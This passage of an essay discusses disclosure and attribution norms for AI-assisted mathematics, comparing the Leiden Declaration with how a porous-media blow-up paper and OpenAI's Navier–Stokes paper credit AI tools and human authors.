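Mathematicians had proposed a rule for such cases three months before the Navier–Stokes dispute. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses and more than 4,400 people have signed, asks authors to disclose the tools they used. It holds human authors solely responsible for correctness and for complete citations. Because AI tools are bad at attributing ideas, it also says authors should actively look for the sources that made a result possible, and should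 state in the publication when they cannot give a satisfactory attribution.

The paper on porous media that Buckmaster and Alpöge released follows part of this advice. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026) names the earlier work in its title. It says its authors used Claude to identify the key elements of the older proof, and used Claude and Codex to write most of the text and keep track of the constants. A reader can tell which published proof they started from and which tasks they gave to the models.

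The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper lists the company as its author, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. Listing a company as the author fits poorly with the Leiden Declaration, under which credit and responsibility belong to people. The admission about de-identified data comes close to meeting the rule, but it appeared in a blog post and covers only two mathematicians, who had already complained in public.

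The rule could produce a stock sentence that every author copies, since nobody who uses a commercial model can trace all its sources. The sentence would be more useful if authors also described what they looked for. OpenAI could state which published papers its staff compared with the proof, whether they searched the training data for unpublished drafts, and from what dates. Where it had not searched, or could not, it would have to say that it does not know whose work the model learned from.
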